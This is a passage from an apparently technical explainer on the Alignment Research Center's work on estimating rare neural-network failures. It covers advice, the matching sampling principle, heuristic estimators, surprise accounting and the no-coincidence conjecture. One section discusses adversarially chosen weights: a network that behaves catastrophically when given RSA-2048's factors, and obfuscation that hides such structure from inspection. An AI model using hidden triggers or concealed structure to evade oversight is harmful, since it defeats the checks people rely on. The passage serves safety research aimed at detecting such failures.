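Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured component, which training selected to give low loss, and a random component. They compare this to the "structure versus randomness" approach that the mathematician Terence Tao has described in number theory. The reference distribution would then cover only the random component, and an estimator would account for the structured one explicitly.

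Gross and colleagues tried treating residual matrices as random. This gave a far better estimate than the worst-case limits that are quick to compute, but the estimate was still too low, apparently because the matrices had kept some structure from training.

ARC proposes that an estimator could receive a more structured weight distribution as advice, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it. At one extreme, a distribution that always gives exactly the trained weights would fit perfectly, but it would leave nothing to treat as random and so would not simplify the estimator's task. The original Gaussian is the opposite extreme, with no structure. A useful distribution has to capture everything training put into the weights that affects the answer, and treat the rest as random.

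There is a general argument that such a description exists. Suppose the weights take up a million bits, and one setting in 2²⁰ has an unusual property. Someone could list all the settings with this property in order and identify any one by its place in the list, which takes only 999,980 bits. Unusual weights therefore always have a shorter description, not counting the fixed number of bits needed to describe the property.

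Recovering the weights from their place in the list could mean checking up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* requires an "efficient compression", a shorter program that rebuilds the original in time proportional to its length. Researchers would first find an estimator that works without advice whenever the weights have no efficient compression. For other weights, the estimator would receive the compressed version as advice and work on that. Researchers hope that any structure that could mislead the estimator also allows an efficient compression, but the counting argument doesn't prove this.

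A short description of a network's weights can be too slow to use. For example, the weights of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, are completely determined by the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed. A short program can therefore produce them, but running it means repeating all of training. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* suggests that the right advice may be a sequence of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

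ARC also doubts that compressing the weights is quite the right idea. A network could first apply a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its original weights and then use the result as its real weights. The result might have a simple structure even though the original weights look random. An estimator would then need a compression of the result, which advice about the original weights would not provide.

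### The matching sampling principle

These ideas about advice are part of a broader conjecture that the Alignment Research Center calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, an estimator given a good enough explanation of how a network works should never do worse than random sampling with the same amount of computation.

Using a network's structure can make it possible to estimate a rare probability with far fewer samples. Suppose a dangerous output requires three conditions, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million samples in total, while observing the dangerous output directly would take around 10¹⁸. But if training has linked the conditions so that they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and an explanation that omits this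 link gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of a trillion.

ARC splits each network's input into a context c and a remainder x. Its principle requires an explanation of the network that lets the estimator find the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. If the principle covered only the average over all inputs, it would be too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could just contain that average. The split prevents this because a short explanation can't list the averages for every context.

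The principle then states that for every architecture M there is an estimator G with the following property. For every setting θ of the weights, there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the mean squared error of averaging 1/ε² random samples, and G may take as long as that sampling would, up to a constant factor. G must also be mechanistic, which ARC has not defined formally. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, but the explanation predicts an average of 0 and gives no reason for the ones. Sampling would return 1, while a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ for n-bit inputs, because the explanation gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave in the same way.

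The principle requires only that the estimator match sampling, because some facts about a network have no explanation. Take a network with 100 input bits and an output of 0 or 1 that depends on only the first 10 bits, in no discernible pattern. The explanation can state that only 1,024 cases matter, but the estimator still has to check them. If it has time to check only 512, it can assume that half of the others give 1, and its mean squared error is about 0.00012. Sampling 512 inputs gives an error of about 0.00049, which is only about four times as large.

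The principle covers every setting of the weights, including trained and adversarial ones, but it guarantees only that an explanation exists. The "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. For every training algorithm T, which turns a random seed s into weights T(s), there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant factor longer than T. The inequality is the same, except that both sides are now averaged over s as well as c.

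Because E has the seed, it can follow the whole training run and build up the explanation as the network is trained. If E takes as long as T, the total running time doubles.

T can be any procedure, including one that trains 1,000 networks and keeps the strangest. In that case, the explainer is given a record of the entire search. ARC considers a search that tries random settings until it finds an unlucky one, whose average output is far from what its structure suggests. Suppose each setting of 1,000 bits gives an unrelated random function with outputs of 0 or 1 on 2⁴⁰ inputs. The most extreme of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions has an average about 37 standard deviations from 1/2, which only the search can explain because the function has no structure that accounts for it.

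An explainer that observed the search can report that the weights are unlucky, but it can't give a short proof, so the estimator has to rely on the report without checking it. ARC accepts this because a solution would come with a guarantee of accuracy for that explainer. Alternatively, the explainer could give advice that the estimator can check, and ARC would then allow the estimator to run longer by a factor equal to the length of θ. In the example, sampling needs about 800 million inputs to detect the deviation, and the extra factor of 1,000 raises that to roughly 70% of all inputs. For a network with billions of weights, ARC does not expect the longer running time to be practical.

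### Networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights deals with networks that have one very wide hidden layer. The first-layer weights W are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the second-layer weights v, which combine the hidden units into one number f(x). A final activation function then turns f(x) into the output. The task is to estimate the average output over Gaussian inputs.

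The Alignment Research Center divides the problem in two. In the first part, the estimator has to match sampling for every v, on average over W. In the second, gradient descent trains v to fit some target function, and an algorithm has to produce the advice from a full record of the training. The second part is needed because training fits v to the particular W in the network, and a bound that holds for each fixed v on average over W may not hold once v depends on W.

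Cumulant propagation, the method that works for random MLPs, drops high-order cumulants because they are small in wide random networks. For a trained v, they can be the largest. Two functions show the difference, and a wide enough hidden layer with a suitable activation function could approximate either one. The first, (x₁² − 1)/√2, depends on a single input. The second is the sum of ±(xᵢ² − 1)/√512 over all 256 inputs, with half the signs plus and half minus. Both have mean 0 and variance 1.

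| Order of cumulant | 256 directions | One direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.0073 | 480 |
| 8 | 0.0024 | 40,320 |

Suppose the final activation function is ReLU. Treating f(x) as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.399, which is within about 0.001 of the truth for the function that uses all 256 directions. For the function that uses one direction, the true average is 0.342, and tracking more cumulants makes the estimate worse. Including cumulants up to the fourth order gives 0.199, and including them up to the sixth gives 1.13. A target function that depends on one input is an ordinary thing for a network to learn.

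ARC's alternative is to describe f directly as a polynomial in the inputs. The terms of degree d form an array with d indices, and the cumulants of f are sums of products of these arrays. In the quadratic case the array is a symmetric matrix A, with f(x) equal to xᵀAx minus its average, and the kth cumulant is

κₖ = 2ᵏ⁻¹ (k − 1)! tr(Aᵏ),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Each factor of A links to the next, and the last links back to the first, forming a loop. Polynomials of higher degree allow many more ways of linking the arrays, and the sum has infinitely many terms.

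The estimator therefore needs the arrays and a way to compute the sum. ARC's solution is to give it the arrays as advice. They fit if the hidden layer has more units than the number of samples the estimator must compete with, and ARC believes an explainer could learn them alongside gradient descent. Computing the sum is harder. If the hidden layer is far larger than the input, the estimator has time to compute it by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC has been looking for terms that the estimator can safely skip. A product contributes much only if every array in it stretches some direction strongly, which is why the function with 256 directions has such small high-order cumulants.

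In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described this work as substantial but unfinished, and did not know whether the eventual algorithm would be faster than sampling in practice. Even when finished, the algorithm would cover only networks with one hidden layer, random first-layer weights and Gaussian inputs. According to the later *Mike's-Eye View*, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which advice has to convey structure.

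### Training on a mechanistic estimate

Another approach is to use the estimator during training. ARC compares the overall plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice after each gradient step. So far, ARC has tested a simpler procedure that uses cumulant propagation throughout, without advice.

In this test, which Wu and colleagues call mechanistic distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a random "teacher". Both have four hidden layers, with 16 units per layer in the teacher and 8 in the student. The loss is the average squared difference between their outputs. For one output A of the teacher and the corresponding output B of the student,

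E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Cumulant propagation with K = 2 estimates all of these quantities if it treats the two networks as one network with 24 units per layer and gives both halves the same input. Gradient descent can reduce the estimate without running either network on any input, because the estimate is a smooth enough function of the student's weights.

Ordinary training used batches of 36 random inputs, which take about as much computation per step as mechanistic distillation. Both methods ran for 256 steps, each with its own tuned learning rate. Mechanistic distillation worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Their guarantees cover random networks, and the student stops being random once training begins. The two methods also make different kinds of errors. A loss estimated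 from random inputs is noisy but right on average, and averaging over 256 steps shrinks its independent errors to about a sixteenth of their original size. The mechanistic estimate has no noise, but it can be wrong in the same direction at every step, and averaging doesn't shrink a constant error.

Optimizing an estimate can also select for weights on which it is wrong, because gradient descent moves towards weights with a low estimated loss, whether the true loss is low or the estimate is too low. A small student trained for 256 steps is a mild test of this problem. The problem would matter much more in ARC's intended application, where the estimate includes a danger too rare to appear in any training batch, so sampling inputs would not reveal an underestimate.

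### Weights chosen by an adversary

An adversary who chooses the weights is the extreme case of selection. If the bound fails for even one setting of the weights, the adversary can choose that setting, so a small d offers no protection. Testing on fresh random inputs still works, so an adversary gains most from failures too rare for testing to find.

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a network that behaves catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Random inputs will practically never contain the factors, and a tester can't construct such an input. Someone who reads the weights might still notice that the network multiplies two numbers and compares the result with a stored number.

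Cryptography suggests that an adversary could hide the structure in a network's weights. The Alignment Research Center notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique scrambles programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. A neural network is also a program, so if someone could scramble its weights this way, no efficient method could reliably recover the original structure from them. This would rule out a general method that efficiently finds whatever structure a set of weights contains, regardless of where the weights came from. But it is a worst-case result about deliberate scrambling, and it doesn't show that ordinary training hides structure in the same way.

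ARC proposes watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights. Whenever the network learned a fact, the estimator's advice would gain it too. If a harmful plan relied on chemistry that no human knows, the advice would include that chemistry, and the estimator could account for it when estimating catastrophic behaviour. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that handling adversarial weights will require access to the process that selected them.

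This reply works only if the record is complete. Someone who downloads a finished network has no record, and neither does a developer who starts training from weights supplied by an adversary. The explainer must also detect structure as it forms, using an amount of compute comparable to training, and put it in a form the estimator can use. No one has proved that this is possible for gradient descent in general.

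Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation. He puts the chance that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena themselves at less than 50%. In the discussion below the post, ARC says it cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights trained on algorithmic tasks, already provides suitable test cases.

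## Arguments that presume independence without naming a distribution

A typical-case bound needs a reference distribution for the weights, or at least for the part of them that an explanation doesn't cover, and nobody can write one down for a trained network. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes an approach that doesn't need one. It treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation, and then revises the estimate. This gives an estimate for any network, however its weights were chosen, but doesn't give the probability that the estimate is wrong.

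### Twin primes

The presumption of independence comes from number theory, where mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove. For example, a twin prime pair is two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random whole number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, but the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is extremely hard to calculate. If we know of no relation between the two events, the natural guess is to treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about 1/(ln N)². This estimate implies that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved.

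The estimate can be wrong by chance. It predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, which should happen a few percent of the time.

An estimate that presumes independence can also be wrong because of a relation that nobody has noticed. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, the known relations matter much less. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime, while divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lowers it. Together, these effects raise the estimate by about 30%.

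Christiano and colleagues call an estimate "defeasible" if a newly noticed relation could overturn it. The probabilities in such an argument measure only chance. They don't include the possibility that someone has overlooked a relation, which is why the argument could give probability 1 to a false statement about consecutive primes.

### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues want a program that does this kind of reasoning by fixed rules. The program, called a heuristic estimator, takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. Unlike a proof checker, which returns no result until the proof is complete, a heuristic estimator always returns a number and revises it when given new arguments.

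Alignment Research Center's *Research update* gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each of the twenty digits counts as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90.

Most useful arguments are less tidy, and an estimator has to combine several of them. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. Given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate of that quantity should not be negative. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, nor should repeating or reordering arguments. The estimate of a product should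 be the product of the estimates when no argument relates the factors. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

Their own candidate was an early form of cumulant propagation, in which the arguments list the cumulants to track and the program sets all the others to zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, so the program sets it to zero. It then gets

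E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 × 0 = −1.2,

which is impossible, since a square is never negative. X and Z are both closely tied to Y, so zero was a poor default. The guess 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is more sensible and gives 0.42. For covariances there are workable rules for such guesses, but Christiano and colleagues found no efficient rule for higher-order cumulants. "Presume independence" is therefore a complete instruction only when no relations are known at all. Once there are some, the default for the rest has to be consistent with them.

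### What takes the place of the distribution

The earlier example had a thousand small errors, each +0.01 or −0.01. Under a reference distribution, their total had a standard deviation of 0.32 and less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 1.7. The presumption of independence leads to the same arithmetic, but its premise is that nobody has given a reason for the errors to be related, rather than that they are independent draws from P.

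The new premise is easier to defend for a trained network because it makes no claim about where the weights came from. Training matters only because it may create relations, and each relation we find becomes another argument. For instance, in the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, the leftover errors were larger for larger numbers. An estimator could use this relation to raise its estimate of the largest error.

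But without a distribution P, we can't check the failure probability by repetition. If the errors came from P, we could draw a million fresh sets and count how many totals exceed 1.7, but here we have only one network with one total. If that total is 5, defenders of the presumption will conclude that someone missed a relation, and no experiment on this network could have shown beforehand that the one-in-a-million figure was wrong. We also can't correct for selection. Someone who picks the worst of N random networks can account for that choice by multiplying the failure probability d by N, but without P there is no d.

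### Counting prime factors

The Alignment Research Center uses a question about whole numbers to show how this differs from sampling. What fraction of the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors? Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Then λ(10) = +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average

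S = (1/2³⁰) × (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)).

Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and get +1 for 530 of them and −1 for 470. Sampling estimates S as 60/1,000 = 0.06.

A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated. Every term in the sum therefore counts as 0 until we calculate it. Checking a number replaces its 0 with +1 or −1 and leaves the other terms unchanged, so each check moves the estimate by 1/2³⁰. After 1,000 checks the estimate is 60/2³⁰, or about 0.00000006.

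Dividing by 1,000 would assume that the billion unchecked numbers have the same proportion of +1s as the 1,000 we checked. If the values are unrelated, the small surplus of +1s in those 1,000 is no evidence about the rest, so the only correct divisor is the number of terms in the sum. This holds even if we choose the 1,000 numbers at random. A mechanistic estimator may use randomness to decide what to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest looks the same.

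If the presumptions are right, the mechanistic estimate is much more accurate than sampling. S would typically be within about 0.00003 of zero, while 1,000 samples give an error of about 0.03. Sampling would need about a billion samples to match that accuracy.

If these presumptions are wrong, the mechanistic estimate can be far worse than sampling. If we replace λ with a function that is +1 for three quarters of all numbers, for a reason nobody has noticed, the true average is 0.5, and sampling will find roughly that. The mechanistic estimate after 1,000 checks is about 500/2³⁰, and it will stay near zero until someone supplies the reason or checks a large share of the billion numbers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that such an estimator "could have terrible performance". Mathematicians have proved the presumption about the average of λ, but not the one about independence.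 ARC claims that if independence failed, an argument would explain why, and someone could give that argument to the estimator as advice.

Christiano and colleagues agree that sampling is more convincing evidence about an average, and they expect realistic reasoning to use both sampling and mechanistic arguments. They ignore a split of 750 to 250 to get the mechanistic part on its own, because that part shows why the average is what it is. ARC's other reason is that training optimizes a network to look good on the inputs that people check, and possibly to fool them, so good behaviour on those inputs is weak evidence about the rest. Nobody has optimized the natural distribution of inputs in this way, so ARC is willing to learn about that distribution from samples.

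### ARC's case against proofs for large networks

The Alignment Research Center considers provable guarantees unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to bound the worst case of every interaction between a network's parts, even interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

These interactions often have no pattern, but the absence of a pattern is hard to prove. ARC points to well-known cases outside machine learning. Nobody can prove that the digits of π are evenly distributed, that certain cryptographic hash functions behave like random functions, or that a gas spreads through a room in some formal models. A simple probabilistic argument supports each claim, but it presumes that there is no structure beyond what people have found.

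Interpretability researchers already reason this way. In one image-recognition network, an early curve-detecting neuron feeds into a later one, and the weights between them suggest that the early neuron activates the later one. A proof would have to rule out another neuron that cancels this effect, but researchers reasonably assume that there isn't one unless somebody finds it.

Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), applied the idea to the transformer that finds the largest of several numbers. His heuristic estimator roughly follows the cubic proof of Gross and colleagues, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. They are a weaker kind of result, though, because an estimate, unlike a proven lower bound, can be too high. Running every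 input through this network shows how good the estimate is, but that wouldn't be possible for a large language model.

### Surprise accounting

If explanations no longer have to be proofs, researchers need another way to tell good ones from bad ones. The Alignment Research Center proposes to measure how surprising a network's behaviour remains once we have the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit. The total is

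surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The explanation takes one bit for each yes-or-no feature of the network it has to specify. This part corresponds to proof length, and the other part to the gap between the bound and the truth.

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top half passes them through seven AND and OR gates and some NOT gates, and the bottom half does the same in a different arrangement. A final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

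| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin flip, or 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noting that the final gate is an OR uses 1 bit and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits of surprise.

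Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits, one for each pair of connections. The pattern gives the two halves a correlation of −0.125 at the final gate, which raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The saving barely offsets the 15 extra bits.

The last row takes 7 more bits, for the seven pairs of gates, and completes the explanation. The bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, and "A or not A" is always true. Unlike the explanations in the two rows above, this is a proof. Checking all 256 inputs would also be a proof, but useless as an explanation, because each case would be a separate coincidence and the total would still be 256 bits.

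The accounting also helps determine when to stop looking for a better explanation. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and then fixed everything else to match, for a total of 23 binary choices. The best explanation found has a total surprise of 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one. For neural networks, ARC hopes to write explanations with adjustable numbers and use gradient descent to reduce the total surprise while the network trains.

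This accounting still depends on a reference distribution. Assigning 1 bit to the OR gate assumes that AND and OR were equally likely beforehand, and the figure of −0.125 assumes that the gates were chosen independently. Doing the same for a neural network requires first deciding what an unremarkable network looks like. Christiano and colleagues sketched an earlier version that simply penalized the length of the explanation, and wrote that they did not know how to measure how surprising an explanation itself is.

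### Errors that are unpredictable on average

Although we can't repeat a single problem, we can try an estimator on many problems and look at its errors. In work done mostly in 2023, the Alignment Research Center tried to formalize the requirement that these errors be unpredictable. If an estimator's estimates are always too low for some recognizable kind of problem, it should give higher estimates for that kind.

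ARC first tried requiring the estimator's current estimate to equal its estimate of its own future estimate. In the square-root example, the estimator returns 90.5 when given only the digit of √101, so its estimate of what it will return once it is also given the digit of √102 should be 90.5 too. A program could satisfy this rule by detecting such inputs and treating them as a special case. The rule is also hard to use in a search for an estimator, because even its simplest instance contains the code of the estimator being sought.

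The next attempt, called accuracy, draws the problem Y at random from a distribution D. Let G(Y|Π) be the estimate given arguments Π, and let X be some feature of the problem. The estimator is X-accurate if

E[(Y − G(Y|Π)) X] = 0, with Y from D.

For X = 1, this means that the estimates are right on average. For other features, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce its mean squared error. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and the estimate is 3c₂. The error, 2c₁, averages zero, but its product with c₁ averages 2, so the estimator is not c₁-accurate. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate corrects this. Linear regression always finds a combination of given features that is accurate for all of them, so the remaining question is whether an efficient program can compute the coefficients.

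ARC's first test case was the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero. For four variables it is

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃,

where Σ₁₂ is the covariance of Z₁ and Z₂. There is one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. With 20 variables there are already about 655 million terms, so an argument might instead supply the sum of some convenient subset of them.

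Suppose that two arguments each supply the sum of 100 terms. The estimator should add the sums if the two sets share no terms, and count the sum only once if the sets are identical. When the covariances are independent standard Gaussians, regression multiplies each sum by 100/(100 + k), where k is the number of shared terms, so the estimate requires k. For sets that are exponentially large but easy to sum, ARC proved that finding the regression coefficients is at least as hard as 3SAT, a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm. ARC also found no reliable way to approximate the coefficients.

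The other test case was the permanent of a matrix. For a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Independence arguments give three quick estimates of it, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all the entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 10, and the estimates are:

- row sums: ½ × 3 × 7 = 10.5
- column sums: ½ × 4 × 6 = 12
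- all entries: ⅛ × 10² = 12.5

For positive matrices, a natural way to merge the estimates is to multiply the first two and divide by the third, which gives 10.08. But ARC found that the merged estimate isn't accurate, in the technical sense, over any natural distribution of matrices.

Regression is accurate by construction, but its estimates can be absurd. For 2-by-2 matrices with independent standard Gaussian entries, the best combination for estimating the permanent is 0.8 times the sum of the row and column estimates, minus 0.4 times the estimate from all entries. For the matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0), this gives −5, although a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. The true value is 0, which the natural merger also gives.

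The Alignment Research Center rejected accuracy as a requirement because that requirement rules out a sensible estimator and favours a strange one. The principle that errors should be unpredictable still has no satisfactory formal version. Even a successful version would be based on estimators' average performance over a chosen distribution of problems, so a user with one particular network would still have to ask whether it was typical of that distribution.

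### The no-coincidence principle

The approach depends on the claim that if a heuristic argument that presumes independence makes an event extremely unlikely, and the event happens anyway, some structure explains it. The Alignment Research Center calls this the no-coincidence principle. Such events would include there being a largest pair of twin primes, or a neural network having an average output many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks.

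Christiano and colleagues support the claim with examples from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic explanation. Primes and their powers together should be split evenly between the two remainders, and the square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes themselves must leave remainder 3 more often. Christiano and colleagues also looked at a random sample from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because they were judging their own arguments. The figure also concerns conjectures that mathematicians found interesting enough to write down, which may have more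 structure than the leftover errors in a network.

The principle is too vague to prove or refute. Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) restate in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. The conjecture concerns random reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3n bits in a way that can be undone. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

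There are 2²ⁿ inputs of that kind. If the circuit behaves like a random function, each output ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect 2ⁿ exceptions to P. The chance of having none is about exp(−2ⁿ), or roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. A circuit with this property should have a reason for it. The conjecture states that a fast checking algorithm exists with two features:

- for every circuit that has property P, some short piece of advice makes the checker accept
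- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept

The checker may be wrong about up to 1% of random circuits, far more than the share with property P, so the advice doesn't have to be a proof. If the conjecture is false, some circuits have a very rare property with no explanation that anyone could check quickly, and trained networks might contain similar cases.

### Wide random networks as a baseline

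Dunbar and Aaronson want a version of the conjecture for neural networks, which requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. They find that this near-independence depends on the activation function.

Take two inputs to a very wide random network, and let k be the correlation between a unit's values on the two inputs, over the random draw of the weights. Using the Hermite expansion of the activation function, with coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, they show that the correlation one layer later is

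C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / (a₀² + a₁² + 2a₂² + 6a₃² + …).

If the correlation k is zero, the next correlation is a₀² divided by the denominator, where a₀ is the activation function's average over a standard Gaussian. The correlation therefore stays at zero only if a₀ is zero. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth for any nonlinear activation function with a₀ = 0, and that otherwise it settles at a positive value.

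ReLU has a₀ = 0.399. Two perpendicular inputs start with a correlation of 0, which rises to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over the next three layers and tends to 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for very different inputs. With 0.399 subtracted from ReLU, a correlation of 0.1 instead falls to about 0.005 in ten layers. Tanh already has a₀ = 0.

With ordinary ReLU, a random network's outputs on different inputs are strongly related even though the weights have no built-in structure. Anyone who presumes independence therefore has to find the right default through a calculation like this one.

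The theorem assumes that the weights are independent Gaussians, with a variance that keeps the signals at a constant size, and that the inputs are a fixed set of equal length, none a multiple of another. It also relies on an expansion in powers of 1/n, where n is the width, and ignores the smaller terms. The remaining dependence is of order 1/n, whereas random reversible circuits have exponentially small dependence. Dunbar and Aaronson note that a network might need exponentially large width to match the circuits.

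They then state a conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs and depth proportional to log n. The rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n entries are all negative. They take no position on whether it is true.

As worded, the property doesn't look rare enough. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of networks would have no such input. The checker would have to accept all of these networks, but it must also reject 99% of networks. Requiring only the first half of the output entries to be negative would raise the expected number to 2^(n/2) and make the property extremely rare, as in the original conjecture. The theorem also doesn't cover the full set of inputs, because that set includes both x and −x, and a tanh network without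 biases gives exactly opposite outputs on these two.

### Wrong without warning, or impossible to explain

Christiano and colleagues themselves give critics of heuristic estimates their best example, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers. Presuming independence, one expects about three solutions with numbers up to a million, and a solution of some size with probability 1, but the equation has none. A search up to a million that found nothing would have been only mild evidence against the estimate, which gives that outcome a probability of about 5%. The estimate fails because a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and all large solutions arise in this way from smaller ones. The equation therefore has either infinitely many solutions or none, and accounting for this relationship between solutions lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

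The presumption of independence worked better on a similar problem. Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fourth power. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, though very sparse ones, and Noam Elkies found one in 1988. Both cases fit the no-coincidence principle, because the estimate that failed did so for a reason. But the two estimates looked equally good until somebody found that reason.

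Estimates of very small probabilities are especially prone to error when they presume independence. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls moving without friction on a pool table, all starting in the left half. Treating the balls as independent implies that any tendency to be on the left decays exponentially with time t. This ignores the possibility that the balls are all moving almost straight up and down in separate lanes, so that they don't collide or leave the left half by time t. The probability of this falls only like 1/t¹⁵, so it eventually accounts for nearly all of the remaining tendency. An estimate of a network's rare failures could go wrong in the same way, and ordinary testing would be too coarse to reveal the error.

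Correct arguments can also mislead if someone chooses which ones to present. In the prime-factor example, a person who reports only numbers with λ = +1 raises the estimate a little each time, and could push it to about 0.5 by reporting all of them. Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Suppose each term of a sum is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the terms average zero. If two debaters take turns revealing terms, one adds 2 each time and the other subtracts only 1, so the estimate keeps climbing. Christiano and colleagues reply that an estimate is a reasonable belief only when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, which replaces the assumption about how the weights were selected with one about how the arguments were selected. They add that the worst problems seem to be confined to badly behaved quantities such as certain infinite sums.

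The other main objection is that the explanations may exist but be impossible to find, as in a deliberately scrambled program. Even the computational no-coincidence conjecture would not settle this, because it would imply only that short advice exists and is quick to check. The Alignment Research Center's answer is again to collect the advice during training. Its own post suggests that good toy examples would be a huge win for this effort, and that continued failure to produce them would be "a huge red flag".

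## Checking an assumption about the weights on a real network

We can check a reference distribution by sampling artificial networks from it and seeing whether the real network stands out among them. Training produces a single set of weights and we can't repeat the draw, so we have only one real network to compare with the samples. This check can expose a bad assumption, but it can't prove that an assumption is correct.

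### The replacement test

The test has four steps:

1. Write down the reference distribution in full, including how the layers are related. "Independent Gaussians with mean zero and the measured variance" is specific enough, but "looks random" is not.
2. Split each weight matrix W into an explained part S and a remainder R, so that W = S + R.
3. Keep S, replace R with a fresh draw from the reference distribution, and compute the error that the guarantee is about. Do this 999 times.
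4. Compute the same error for the real network, and count the draws with an error at least as large.

If k draws have an error at least as large, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (999 + 1).

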